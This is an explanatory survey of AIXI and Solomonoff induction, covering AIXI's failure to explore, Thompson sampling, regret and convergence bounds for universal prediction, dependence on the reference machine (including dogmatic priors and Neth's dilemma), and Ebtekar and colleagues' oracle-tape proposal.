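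In pure prediction, every wrong belief about the next observation gets tested. A weather forecaster, for example, finds out whether it rained whatever the forecast was. But an agent sees only the result of the action it took, so a guarantee about predicting the percepts that occur doesn't cover those that other actions would have produced.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally on average in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The problem affects every Bayes-optimal agent whose class includes all computable environments, whatever its starting weights.

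The proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses an environment with a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and an exploratory action that leads into a long corridor without rewards. The corridor gets longer as the agent ages, so entering it always forfeits nearly all the reward that still matters to the agent. If AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often, the true value of its policy would be close to zero each time. Since AIXI learns the value of its own policy, its estimate would also have to approach zero. But the true environment always predicts correctly, so it never loses weight, and the safe action is worth 1/2 there. AIXI's estimate of the best it can do therefore can't fall below half of that environment's starting weight. This is a contradiction, so AIXI must eventually stop entering the corridor.

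A second environment could be identical up to that point but give a reward of 1 for the exploratory action from then on. AIXI has seen the same history, so it keeps choosing the safe action and gets 1/2 less reward at every step than the exploratory action would give. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". How early it sets in depends on the prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes a prior that can prevent all exploration for as long as the expected reward stays above a chosen threshold.

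All agents that never randomise share part of this problem. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the discount weights are computable, no deterministic policy comes to act optimally in every computable environment. An agent that does well where "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0 must eventually stop making long runs of "down". It will then miss the reward in an environment where, from that time on, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1. They also show that for some kinds of discounting, including geometric, an agent like AIXI with added bursts of exploration can be optimal on average in the long run in all deterministic computable environments, but no such agent is computable.

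### Exploring by sampling an environment

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, is one way around this problem. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) applies it to the same kind of mixture that AIXI uses. The agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights, instead of averaging over all of them. It acts as if that environment were the true one for long enough to cover most of the reward that matters to it, then draws again.

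In the coffee example, the program in which pressing B is rewarded has a weight of 0.04, so each draw has a 4% chance of picking it. If it is picked, the agent presses B. The weight stays at 0.04 until the agent tries B, so the probability that it still hasn't after 100 draws is less than 2%. AIXI, with the same beliefs, would never try B.

Leike and colleagues prove that, in every environment of the class, the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value still achievable from its current position shrinks to zero. The proof gives no rate, so this could take an extremely long time. If the environment also allows recovery from mistakes and the discount weights meet some mild conditions, the agent's average reward per step approaches that of the best policy followed from the start.

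The extra exploration can greatly reduce reward. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.99 per pull, and one of 1,000 others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 pulls, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and loses about 10 compared with someone who knows the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines before it finds the best one and loses about 500. Leike and colleagues use this kind of case to show that their agent can do far worse than the Bayes-optimal one by the Bayesian measure.

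The guarantee also offers no protection against traps. It compares the agent with the best that is still possible from its current situation, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal because nothing it could do would help. An agent with this guarantee also has to try every trap, in case there is a reward behind it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that in an environment with real dangers, such exploration ends with the agent destroyed or incapacitated, and that it is therefore reasonable for AIXI to decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk. That seems right where a mistake can be final, but it is harder to defend never trying the second button on a coffee machine, where the worst outcome is an empty cup.

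## In what sense is no other predictor more accurate?

Stronger guarantees are possible for pure prediction than for AIXI's choice of actions. The main one is that a computable predictor's total log loss can be lower than Solomonoff induction's by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends on the predictor but not on the data or its length.

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. The loss is one bit if the predictor gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, and two bits if it gave 1/4. A predictor that was certain has zero loss if it was right and infinite loss if it was wrong. The employee who gave the fourth coffee a chance of 84% has a loss of a quarter of a bit if it comes and 2.6 bits if it doesn't.

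### The proof in three lines

Probabilities multiply from step to step, so their logarithms add up. The total log loss on a string $x$ is therefore $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole string. Let $\xi$ be a mixture of hypotheses $\nu_j$ with weights $w_j$, and let $L$ stand for total log loss. For every member $\nu_i$ and every string $x$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\xi(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(x) &\;\ge\; w_i\,\nu_i(x)\\
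-\log_2 \xi(x) &\;\le\; -\log_2 \nu_i(x) + \log_2(1/w_i)\\
L(\xi,x) - L(\nu_i,x) &\;\le\; \log_2(1/w_i).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line, a property called dominance, holds because $w_i\,\nu_i(x)$ is a term in the sum and none of the other terms is negative. The second line takes logarithms and changes the sign. The third rewrites this as an upper bound on the mixture's regret, which is its extra loss compared with $\nu_i$.

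In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) suggests averaging the forecasts of 1,000 commercial stock-market programs when nobody knows which of them is any good. With equal weights, the average loses at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits more than the best program over any number of trading days. By the same inequality, an investor who divides capital equally among the programs and never moves any between them ends up with at least a thousandth of what they would have had by giving it all to the best program.

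In the universal prior $M$, a hypothesis with a code of length $\ell$ has weight $w = 2^{-\ell}$, so $\log_2(1/w)$ is the length of its code. A predictor with a 1,000-bit code can therefore beat $M$ by at most 1,000 bits in total. That could average one bit per prediction over a thousand predictions, the difference between knowing the answer and tossing a coin, but at most a millionth of a bit per prediction over a billion.

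The competing predictors include every weather model, spam filter and neural network that a computer can run. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the bound is loose, because writing out the weights takes 16 billion bits. But a program that trains such a network from scratch on the history so far, each time it makes a prediction, is also a predictor, and its code might fit into a million bits.

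### Why the proof needs no assumption about the data

Nothing in the three lines depends on where $x$ came from. The data could come from a physical process, a coin, or an opponent who knows exactly how the predictor works. Ebtekar and colleagues state the result for this last case, with the opponent choosing every bit.

This is possible because the theorem guarantees only that no short program will predict much better than $M$, not that $M$ will predict well. On a million coin flips, $M$ loses about a million bits, and so does every other predictor that doesn't have the results built in. Averaged over all strings of a given length, every predictor, including $M$, loses at least one bit per step. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the earlier result that no method can beat chance without a starting preference.

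The proof also doesn't use the preference for short programs, since it works for any positive weights. Sterkenburg concludes that dominance makes $M$ a good predictor, and that it is unclear what simplicity adds. This is partly right, but the weights can't be entirely arbitrary. They add up to at most one, so only finitely many programs can have a weight above any given positive level, and all sufficiently long programs must have tiny weights. Some preference for short programs is therefore unavoidable, though the proof doesn't determine which short programs should get the most weight.

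### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

A guarantee of actual accuracy requires an assumption about the data. Solomonoff assumed that some computable probability distribution $\mu$ generates them, and proved in 1978 that $M$'s predictions then approach the true probabilities. For binary data, Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, writes the theorem as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\big[(M(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(x_t \mid x_{<t}))^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

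up to an additive constant. Here $x_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over the sequences that $\mu$ could produce, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$'s probabilities.

If that program has 1,000 bits, the squared errors over an endless sequence add up to at most about 347 on average. Each step where $M$ is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so on average there are at most about 34,700 such steps. By the same reasoning, $M$ is off by 0.5 or more at no more than about 1,400 steps on average. In a sequence of a billion bits, $M$ would therefore be within 0.1 of the true probability at more than 99.99% of the steps on average.

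The theorem follows from the regret bound. Since $\mu$ is a member of the mixture, $M$'s expected total log loss exceeds $\mu$'s by at most $K(\mu)$ bits, or $K(\mu)\ln 2$ with natural logarithms. This excess is the sum of the expected excesses at each step. If the true probability of a 1 is $p$ and $M$ gives it $q$, the expected excess at that step is at least $2(p-q)^2$. For example, with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$, the expected excess is 0.0204 and the lower bound is 0.02. The squared errors therefore add up to at most half the total excess, which is the bound in the theorem.

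Solomonoff uses this theorem in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008) to argue for rescaling $M$ so that its predictions add up to one. Rescaling never lowers the probability of a string, so it can only tighten the bound. Peter Gács proved the theorem for the unscaled version, but Solomonoff says the constant is much larger there.

Even if the average error is low, some runs could have very large errors. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) bounds the probability of such runs, using a closely related measure of error that compares the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that the total error in a single run exceeds $K(\mu)\ln 2$ by more than $c$ is at most $e^{-c/2}$. If $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits, the total exceeds 713 in fewer than one run in 20,000.

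### Sequences that follow a rule

Some sequences involve no chance, such as the binary digits of π. Suppose a program of $\ell$ bits prints such a sequence. A predictor that always guesses the bit with the higher probability under $M$ will make at most $\ell$ mistakes, however long the sequence is.

The predictor can make a mistake only when at least half of the remaining weight is on programs that predicted the wrong bit. Those programs are then discarded, so each mistake cuts the remaining weight to half or less. The total weight starts at no more than one, and the program that prints the sequence always keeps its weight of $2^{-\ell}$. After $\ell + 1$ mistakes, the total would be less than the weight of this one program, so the predictor can make at most $\ell$ mistakes.

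In the earlier example, "repeat 01" took 5 bits, so $M$ can make at most five mistakes on 010101 and its continuation. If a program for the digits of π takes 500 bits, the limit is 500 mistakes in infinitely many digits. The shortest-program rule can make many more mistakes because each one may eliminate only the program used for that prediction.

Hutter gives a similar bound on how far $M$'s probabilities for the correct bits fall short of 1. These shortfalls add up to at most $\ell \ln 2$, or about 0.69 for each bit of the program. This follows because if $M$ assigns probability $a$ to the correct bit, the shortfall $1 - a$ is never more than the log loss $-\ln a$ at that step.

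### Any data or any rival

In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) distinguishes two things people might mean by a universal predictor. A universally optimal predictor does almost as well as any other possible method on any data. A universally reliable predictor does almost as well as someone who knows the process that generates the data, whatever that process is.

$M$ is nearly optimal in two senses. On every sequence, its total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's code. On data from a computable distribution $\mu$, its expected total log loss exceeds that of any predictor, including uncomputable ones, by at most about $K(\mu)$. This second bound covers every predictor because none has a lower expected log loss on data from $\mu$ than $\mu$ itself.

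Suppose someone tosses a fair coin a million times, and a rival program happens to contain the results. The rival's log loss is zero and $M$'s is about a million bits. The first guarantee still holds, because the rival's code is about a million bits long. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a sharper version of the bound, which shows that a rival can do much better than $M$ only if its code contains information about the data that $M$ lacks. The second guarantee holds too. On almost all the other sequences that the coin could have produced, the rival would have given an actual result probability zero, making its log loss infinite. If describing a fair coin takes 6 bits, as in the earlier example, $M$'s log loss is at most 6 bits more than the unavoidable one bit per toss.

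Ebtekar and colleagues consider the second guarantee weak, because nobody can limit how complex the world is and $K(\mu)$ may be very high. The first guarantee depends on the complexity of the rival predictor, which is limited because people can use only predictors they can write down or find. They also point out that $\mu$ is ambiguous, since the "true" distribution could be a mixture of everything that seemed plausible at the start, the single distribution that fits best, or one that gives probability one to exactly what happened. These arguments are convincing for someone choosing between prediction methods, but someone who wants to know how often the forecasts will be wrong still needs an assumption about the data.

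The first guarantee can help even when no computable distribution generates the data. Hutter's example is a coin whose chance of heads no program can compute, but Laplace's method, which estimates this chance from the tosses so far, is a short program. After a million tosses of a roughly fair coin, it has lost only about 10 bits more than someone who knew the exact chance. $M$ loses at most a constant more than Laplace's method, so it learns to predict the coin too. If the chance is computable, $M$ does better in the long run, because its excess loss stops growing while that of Laplace's method keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of tosses.

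### When the errors come

All these bounds limit a total rather than the error at a particular step. If $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits, the convergence theorem allows the largest possible error at each of the first 346 steps. The bounds also hold only up to a constant that depends on the reference machine, and this constant can matter most when there is little data.

Solomonoff infers from the finite total that the errors in individual bits must shrink faster than $1/n$. This is true of most steps but not all, because a finite total allows rare large errors, such as the spike in the probability of a 0 after exactly a million ones.

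Hutter concedes that such caution at simple numbers looks odd but doesn't find it absurd. People expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early human embryo follows the powers of two. The spikes in caution can't be large too often, because their total is finite. Observers also rarely know exactly when a sequence began, and averaging over the possible starting points would smooth the spikes out.

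New errors can also appear after a long period of success. Solomonoff imagines asking a system questions about algebra until its errors are small, then suddenly switching to linguistics, where nobody would expect the errors to stay small. The theorem allows for this because a source that covers both subjects has a longer description than one that covers only algebra, so the limit on the total error is higher. But someone who has seen only the algebra questions can't tell from the low error rate how much error is still to come.

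To bound the errors that remain, one needs to know how much the history reveals about the source. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber worked this out in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (2007), replacing the complexity of $\mu$ with its complexity given the data so far. In one version, the expected future error after $n$ observations is at most

$$\big[K(\mu \mid x_{1:n}) + K(n)\big]\ln 2,$$

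up to a constant. The first term is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$ with the help of the history.

Hutter illustrates the difference with an endless series of identical pictures, where describing the picture takes a million bits. The bound on total error is then on the order of a million, which is no help to someone who has already seen the picture several times. But once the first picture is in the history, a short instruction to repeat it describes the whole source, so the new bound allows only a small, constant amount of further error. This bound is less helpful when the history contains little information about what comes next, as in the switch from algebra to linguistics.

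Sterkenburg notes that $M$ can't be expected to give the correct bits a probability approaching one on every sequence where some computable predictor does. Suppose a rival gives the wrong bit a probability of about $1/n$ at step $n$. This probability shrinks to zero, but the rival's total log loss grows roughly like $\log_2 n$. A predictor that was perfect except for losing one bit at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would have about the same total loss, although its probabilities for the correct bits would never converge to one. The regret bound alone can't rule out that $M$ behaves this way.

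### Counting mistakes

Log loss rewards a predictor for expressing uncertainty, but many decisions must be yes or no. A doctor operates or doesn't, and a spam filter delivers a message or blocks it. The simplest way to score yes/no guesses is to count the mistakes.

On data from a computable distribution, guessing with $M$ still works well. Hutter proves a bound for any loss between 0 and 1 per step, including mistakes. If $L_M$ is the expected total loss from acting on $M$'s predictions and $L_\mu$ is that from acting on the true probabilities, then

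$$\sqrt{L_M} - \sqrt{L_\mu} \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,K(\mu)\ln 2},$$

again up to a constant inside the root. With $K(\mu)$ at 1,000 bits, the right-hand side is about 37. If someone who knows $\mu$ makes a million mistakes, $M$ makes at most about 7.6% more. At 100 million mistakes, the excess is below 0.8%. Hutter had already shown in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (1999) that if the informed predictor makes only finitely many errors, so does $M$. According to Schmidhuber, no predictor can in general improve on a gap that grows like the square root of the informed predictor's loss.

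Without an assumption about the data, the guarantee fails. Ebtekar and colleagues, drawing on an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963, describe an adversary who always makes the next bit the one that $M$ gives the lower probability, so $M$'s prediction is wrong every time. But every bit is either 0 or 1, so either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. After a million bits, $M$ has made a million mistakes and the better of these two rules has made at most 500,000. Both rules are very short programs, so the length of a rival's program can't limit $M$'s regret when regret is counted in mistakes.

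The log-loss guarantee still holds on this sequence. $M$ never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per step. A predictor that always gives both bits 1/2 loses exactly one bit per step, and $M$ can lose only a constant more than that in total. $M$'s probabilities must therefore be very close to 1/2 almost all the time, with the wrong bit slightly favored. A count of mistakes scores a forecast of 49.9% for the correct bit the same as one of 1%. Under log loss, however, "always 0" has infinite loss as soon as the first 1 appears.

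If $M$ guessed at random, choosing 1 with the probability it assigns to 1, it would be wrong only about half the time on this adversary's sequence. But it would do worse on ordinary data. If each bit has a 60% chance of being 1, always guessing 1 is wrong 40% of the time, while guessing 1 at random 60% of the time is wrong 48% of the time.

### Why the bad sequence is unnatural

No program can print the adversary's sequence, because $M$ makes at most $\ell$ mistakes on the output of an $\ell$-bit program, and it makes a mistake at every step of this sequence. A random source with computable probabilities has zero probability of producing the whole sequence. A fair coin, for example, would match the first 20 bits about once in a million attempts, and each further bit would halve the chance.

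Computing more than a small number of the sequence's bits is hopeless. The adversary has to know $M$'s probabilities precisely enough to tell which bit is more probable. As Ebtekar and colleagues explain, this means waiting for the slowest programs of the relevant length to finish, and that time grows faster than any computable function. Among Turing machines with five internal states, the slowest one that eventually stops runs for 47,176,870 steps. With six states, a known machine runs for so many steps that nobody could write the number out in ordinary digits. Predicting about as well as any short, fast program takes far less computation. It multiplies that program's running time by a factor that grows only exponentially with the program's length.

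This protection applies only to $M$ itself. An adversary can run any approximation that works on a real computer and do the opposite of what it predicts. Ebtekar and colleagues speculate that a regret bound for mistakes and other losses may still exist for $M$. The bound would have to account for how much information the data contain about which programs eventually stop, because the adversary's sequence depends on exactly this information. They leave the precise bound to future work.

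## How much depends on the choice of reference machine?

The choice of reference machine can determine any finite number of early guesses in Solomonoff prediction, but switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total loss. The choice can have a lasting effect on AIXI, where it can determine how the agent behaves for its whole life.

### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem limits how much two universal machines can disagree. For any two of them, $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

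$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad\text{and}\quad 2^{-c} \le \frac{M_U(x)}{M_V(x)} \le 2^{c}$$

for every string $x$. The constant is roughly the length of the interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs, taking the longer of the two directions. If it is 1,000 bits, a predictor based on $U$ loses at most 1,000 bits more than one based on $V$, whatever the data.

Most inequalities about Kolmogorov complexity hold only up to an additive constant, as *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) notes, so they still hold if the reference machine changes. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in the field prove only what is true for every universal machine and treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant.

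Sterkenburg objects that this depends on what one fixes first. The difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero if one fixes two machines and then lets the data grow, but it can be arbitrarily large if one fixes the data and then chooses the machines. For example, for any file there is a universal machine that prints the file if the program starts with 0 and otherwise runs the rest of the program as $U$ would. The file's complexity on this machine is one bit.

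The same trick works for forecasts. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter show that mixing a universal prior with any computable hypothesis gives another universal prior. Suppose the hypothesis "a million zeros, then ones forever" gets 99.9% of the weight and an ordinary $M$ gets 0.1%. After a million zeros, the probability that the next bit is 1 is at least 99.9% under this prior.

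Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls machines with such priors "gruesome", after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if someone has observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green". The second hypothesis seems simpler, but only in a language that has a basic word for green and none for grue.

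One more 0 eliminates the gruesome prior's false hypothesis and leaves the ordinary $M$. The gruesome prior's total log loss is at most $\log_2 1000$, or about ten bits, higher than that of $M$. A longer run of mistakes requires a more lopsided prior. If a predictor rates 1 more likely than 0 at a thousand steps of an endless string of zeros, it must have given "print zeros forever" a starting weight of at most $2^{-1000}$. But the definition of a universal machine allows such weights. If the interpreter is longer than the dataset, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for that dataset.

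The constant can also matter for systems trained to imitate $M$. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on one machine's prior and tested on another's. The predictor's error bound keeps the same form, but the training error is multiplied by up to $4^c$. An interpreter of only ten bits would make that factor about a million.

### Why some preference is unavoidable

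Giving all hypotheses equal weight would avoid the choice of machine, but it would also prevent learning. In the earlier puzzle, a function on the numbers 0 to 18 maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, and with equal weights we can only guess its value at 0. Ebtekar and colleagues prove the general result, a No Free Lunch theorem, by counting. If a function has $n$ inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and we have seen $m$ of its values, then $k^{n-m}$ functions fit. Exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them give each possible output at any new input.

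In the puzzle, most people would still choose $f(x) = x$. But

$$g(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, fits the three observations equally well and maps 0 to 9. One might object that $g$ comes from a large family, the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and that some member of a family this size will fit three points by accident. The straight lines number only 361. However, $g$ also belongs to a family of 361, the polynomials $x^3 - 4x^2 + ax + b$.

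That family looks rigged only to someone who already prefers straight lines. Learning theory gives a reason to use a small family, which is that its members are unlikely to fit the data by luck, but no way to know which small family contains the truth. On a machine with $g$ as a built-in instruction, $g$ would have a short description and the straight line might need a longer one. Choosing a machine is therefore one way to state a preference among functions, which every learner needs in some form.

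### The search for a natural machine

If some machine were the most natural one, everybody could use it. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts from the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. A universal machine fed random bits may emulate another machine, which may in turn emulate a third. If this random walk spent a stable share of its time on each machine, those shares would be weights that depend on no particular machine. Müller proves that no such stable distribution exists over all machines, and argues that the same obstacle would defeat every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine. Restricting the walk to some subclass of machines might still remove part of it.

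Averaging over machines doesn't remove the arbitrary choice either, because the weights given to the machines are also an arbitrary choice. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior on the universal machines and finds that, as long as it covers all of them, the result is the same class of priors as before.

Leike and Hutter discuss a more modest rule, which accepts a machine only if it and a trusted reference machine can each simulate the other using a short interpreter. They point out that somebody still has to choose the trusted machine. A commenter on the forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* suggests that every candidate has its own bias: Turing machines favour worlds that change in discrete steps, English favours explanations in terms of minds, and some other language would favour continuous mathematics.

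### How a bad prior can trap AIXI

A bad prior costs a predictor a limited number of bits, but it can control AIXI forever. Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as always pressing the hot-water button on the office coffee machine. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior is

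$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, $\nu$ has about 99% of the total weight and $\xi$ about 1%.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts predict the same percepts, so their relative weights never change. If it deviates, it gets nothing under $\nu$ and at most the maximum reward of 1 per step under $\xi$. AIXI therefore expects at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ per step from deviating, just under 0.01. It will keep pressing the hot-water button as long as it expects more than 0.01 per step from doing so. If hot water gives a reward of 0.05, AIXI may never try the next button, even if that button makes excellent coffee.

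The contrast with prediction is clearest when the agent's task is to guess bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 per step, less than the 1/2 that random guessing would earn. A dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to this policy. Solomonoff induction, on any reference machine, makes only finitely many mistakes if the bits follow a computable rule. AIXI also does well if its horizon is a single step, because future punishment then doesn't affect its choices.

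A forecaster's wrong beliefs about the next bit all get tested, because it sees each bit whatever it predicted. But a dogmatic prior can make AIXI believe that a certain action leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then never takes that action, so it never observes anything that counts against the belief. Thompson sampling would eventually test the belief, but if it were true, the agent would receive zero reward from then on.

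For this reason, AIXI has no invariance theorem. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI get almost the same reward as that policy in every environment. For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps, they also construct an "indifference prior" under which all policies are equally good. Its reference machine reads $m$ random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's first $m$ actions, so the percepts in that period don't depend on what the agent does.

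These results undermine most of AIXI's claim to be optimal. AIXI is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments, but so is every other policy. It also scores highest on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, but only if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The earlier guarantee for ergodic Markov decision processes still holds, but only for a mixture restricted to that class.

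Leike and Hutter call both constructions unnatural, but requiring short interpreters wouldn't reliably exclude them. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. For the ordinary machine to run the dogmatic machine's programs, the interpreter mainly has to describe $\pi$, and a policy like "always do nothing" has a short description. The rule would exclude the indifference machine for a long-lived agent, because its interpreter takes $m$ bits, but it could accept a dogmatic machine that keeps AIXI following a simple bad policy.

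### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that the choice of machine matters little in the long run. Any two universal priors give positive probability to the same events, so David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem implies that their forecasts become arbitrarily close as data accumulate, with probability one according to either prior. But Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of these predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

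When critics object that nobody can compute the universal prior, defenders reply that people can use computable approximations. Neth argues that defenders can't also rely on convergence to answer the objection about the choice of reference machine, because approximations don't have to converge.

The argument uses Putnam's adversary, who always picks the outcome to which a predictor assigns the lower probability. If the predictor is computable, so is the adversary's sequence, and the predictor gives that infinite sequence probability zero. Every approximation therefore rules out some computable pattern in advance, and two approximations may rule out different ones.

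For example, one predictor might treat every sequence as fair coin flips, while another gives half its weight to coin flips and half to "zeros forever". After ten zeros, the second is 99.9% sure that only zeros will follow, while the first still gives each bit a probability of 1/2 and gives an endless run of zeros probability zero. Their disagreement grows with each further zero. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalises this. If one prior gives positive probability to something to which another gives probability zero, the first also gives positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement.

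If one accepted only approximations that rule out the same things, they would all exclude the same computable patterns from the start. The universal prior was attractive because it excludes none. An anonymous referee suggested instead treating the uncomputable prior as one's real beliefs and the approximations only as tools for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical agent could hold such beliefs, since it seems able to represent and act on only a computable prior.

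The dilemma is sound, but it shows only that approximations may disagree forever. If two approximations both predict nearly as well as every short, fast program, and one such program gives the true probabilities of the data, both will converge to those probabilities and hence to each other. Neth says any such agreement requires assuming more about the world than computability, and this argument does. The assumption is still mild compared with those in most of statistics.

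### Background information on a tape

Ebtekar and colleagues answer the charge of arbitrariness without appealing to the long run. They give the reference machine a second input tape, the oracle tape, which holds all the information available to the predictor. It could contain a snapshot of the web, including programming languages, datasets and trained models. The reference machine and this tape together form an information vantage point. The prior $M^q(x)$ is the probability that the machine prints output beginning with $x$ when its oracle tape contains $q$ and its program consists of random bits.

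A hypothesis now gets a high prior weight if a short program can find it on the tape or build it from the tape's contents, even if the hypothesis isn't simple in any absolute sense. For example, a large language model has billions of parameters, but a program that loads it from a known address is short.

How much could a rival predictor with code $p$ gain over $M^q$? Let $L(M^{p,q}, x)$ be the log loss of a universal predictor that has both $p$ and $q$ on its tape. The information that $p$ contains about the data $x$, beyond what is in $q$, is the reduction in loss from adding $p$:

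$$I^q(p:x) = L(M^q, x) - L(M^{p,q}, x).$$

Writing $\mu_p$ for the rival's predictions, Theorem 3 of the paper is

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\le\; I^q(p:x) - I^p(q:x) \;\le\; I^q(p:x),$$

up to a constant that depends only on the reference machine.

The proof uses the fact that a universal predictor with the rival's code on its tape can run that code, so $L(M^p, x)$ exceeds the rival's loss by at most a constant. The regret is therefore at most $L(M^q, x) - L(M^p, x)$ plus that constant. Subtracting $L(M^{p,q}, x)$ from both terms gives the middle expression.

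Suppose that on some data $M^q$ loses 5,000 bits, $M^p$ would lose 4,500, and a predictor with both $p$ and $q$ on its tape would lose 4,200. The rival's code then contains 800 bits of information about the data that the tape lacks, and the tape contains 300 bits that the code lacks. So, ignoring the constant, the rival can beat $M^q$ by at most 500 bits.

The older bound depends on the length of the rival's code, so it is useless when that code is infinitely long. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a randomised algorithm whose code includes an endless supply of random bits. Those bits contain almost no information about the data, so the new bound can still be small.

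By Theorem 5, even a clever engineer cannot write a program that creates the missing information. If a program of $r$ bits uses the tape and any number of coin flips to produce a predictor, that predictor contains on average at most $r$ bits of information about the data beyond what the tape contains, again up to a constant. The proof also shows that the chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits or more through luck is at most one in a million, because guessing 20 unknown bits correctly is about that unlikely.

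To apply this to human engineers, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that all physical processes are computable, including those in the engineer's brain. Whatever the engineer knows or can look up belongs on the tape, so any predictor the engineer designs is the product of that tape, a small amount of new code and some chance. They conclude that no realistic predictor will substantially outperform $M^q$.

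### How much choice is left

Using the tape still leaves the choice of machine open. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any finite tape could be built into another universal machine, on which their method would be ordinary Solomonoff induction. Their proposal therefore amounts to a rule that the chosen machine should give access to everything the predictor's user can look up.

The underlying machine $U$ still determines the constants. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people agree on a common $U$, choose it to keep the constants small, and put interpreters for all other machines they use on the tape. Switching to one of those machines then adds only the length of its address and a small constant to the description length. This convention is sensible, but the theorems can't justify it, because they also hold for a contrived $U$ with enormous constants.

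The order of the data on the tape also affects the prior. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the Library of Babel, an imaginary library by Jorge Luis Borges that holds every possible 410-page book. It is useless as a source because directions to a book would be about as long as the book itself, unless the book were somewhere easy to describe, such as *Hamlet* on an altar. Similarly, two people with identical information could arrange it differently and get different priors. The effect is limited, because an address on a tape of $10^{21}$ bits takes about 70 bits plus some overhead, while the lack of a trained model on the tape could add billions of bits.

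Predictions depend on whether past data goes on the tape or at the front of the history. Suppose the past is a long run of zeros. If it is in the history, the predicted probability of a 1 goes to zero as the run gets longer. If it is on the tape, this probability never falls below a fixed positive level, because the predictor must also perform well relative to predictors such as "always 1", and the comparison covers only the new data. Putting past data on the tape limits the regret in each new episode separately, but the limit on total regret then grows with the number of episodes. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend keeping past episodes in the history to minimize total loss.

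This reply deals with half of Neth's dilemma. The bound holds for data of any length, so the case for $M^q$ no longer depends on different priors eventually agreeing. But $M^q$ can't be computed either, and every computable substitute still fails to predict some sequence. The theorems also cover only log loss in prediction, so they don't prevent dogmatic priors from trapping AIXI, though a well-chosen machine would give less weight to the elaborate threats in those priors.

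### The dispute over Occam's razor

Many accounts present Solomonoff induction as a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Sterkenburg doubts that it supports this advice. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives more likely outcomes shorter descriptions. Every prior, even one that makes it likely that emeralds will turn blue, is therefore a preference for simplicity in some language. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this, and write that simplicity seems to be a catch-all term for any preference we might have.

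Past success can't justify such a preference either, so they follow the philosopher Gerhard Schurz and replace simplicity with accessibility. A predictor should keep up with the methods that people could have used, but it need not match one that nobody could have found. In the number puzzle, a short program could pick $f(x) = x$ after the first observation, but picking the cubic $g$ would have required information equivalent to all three observations.

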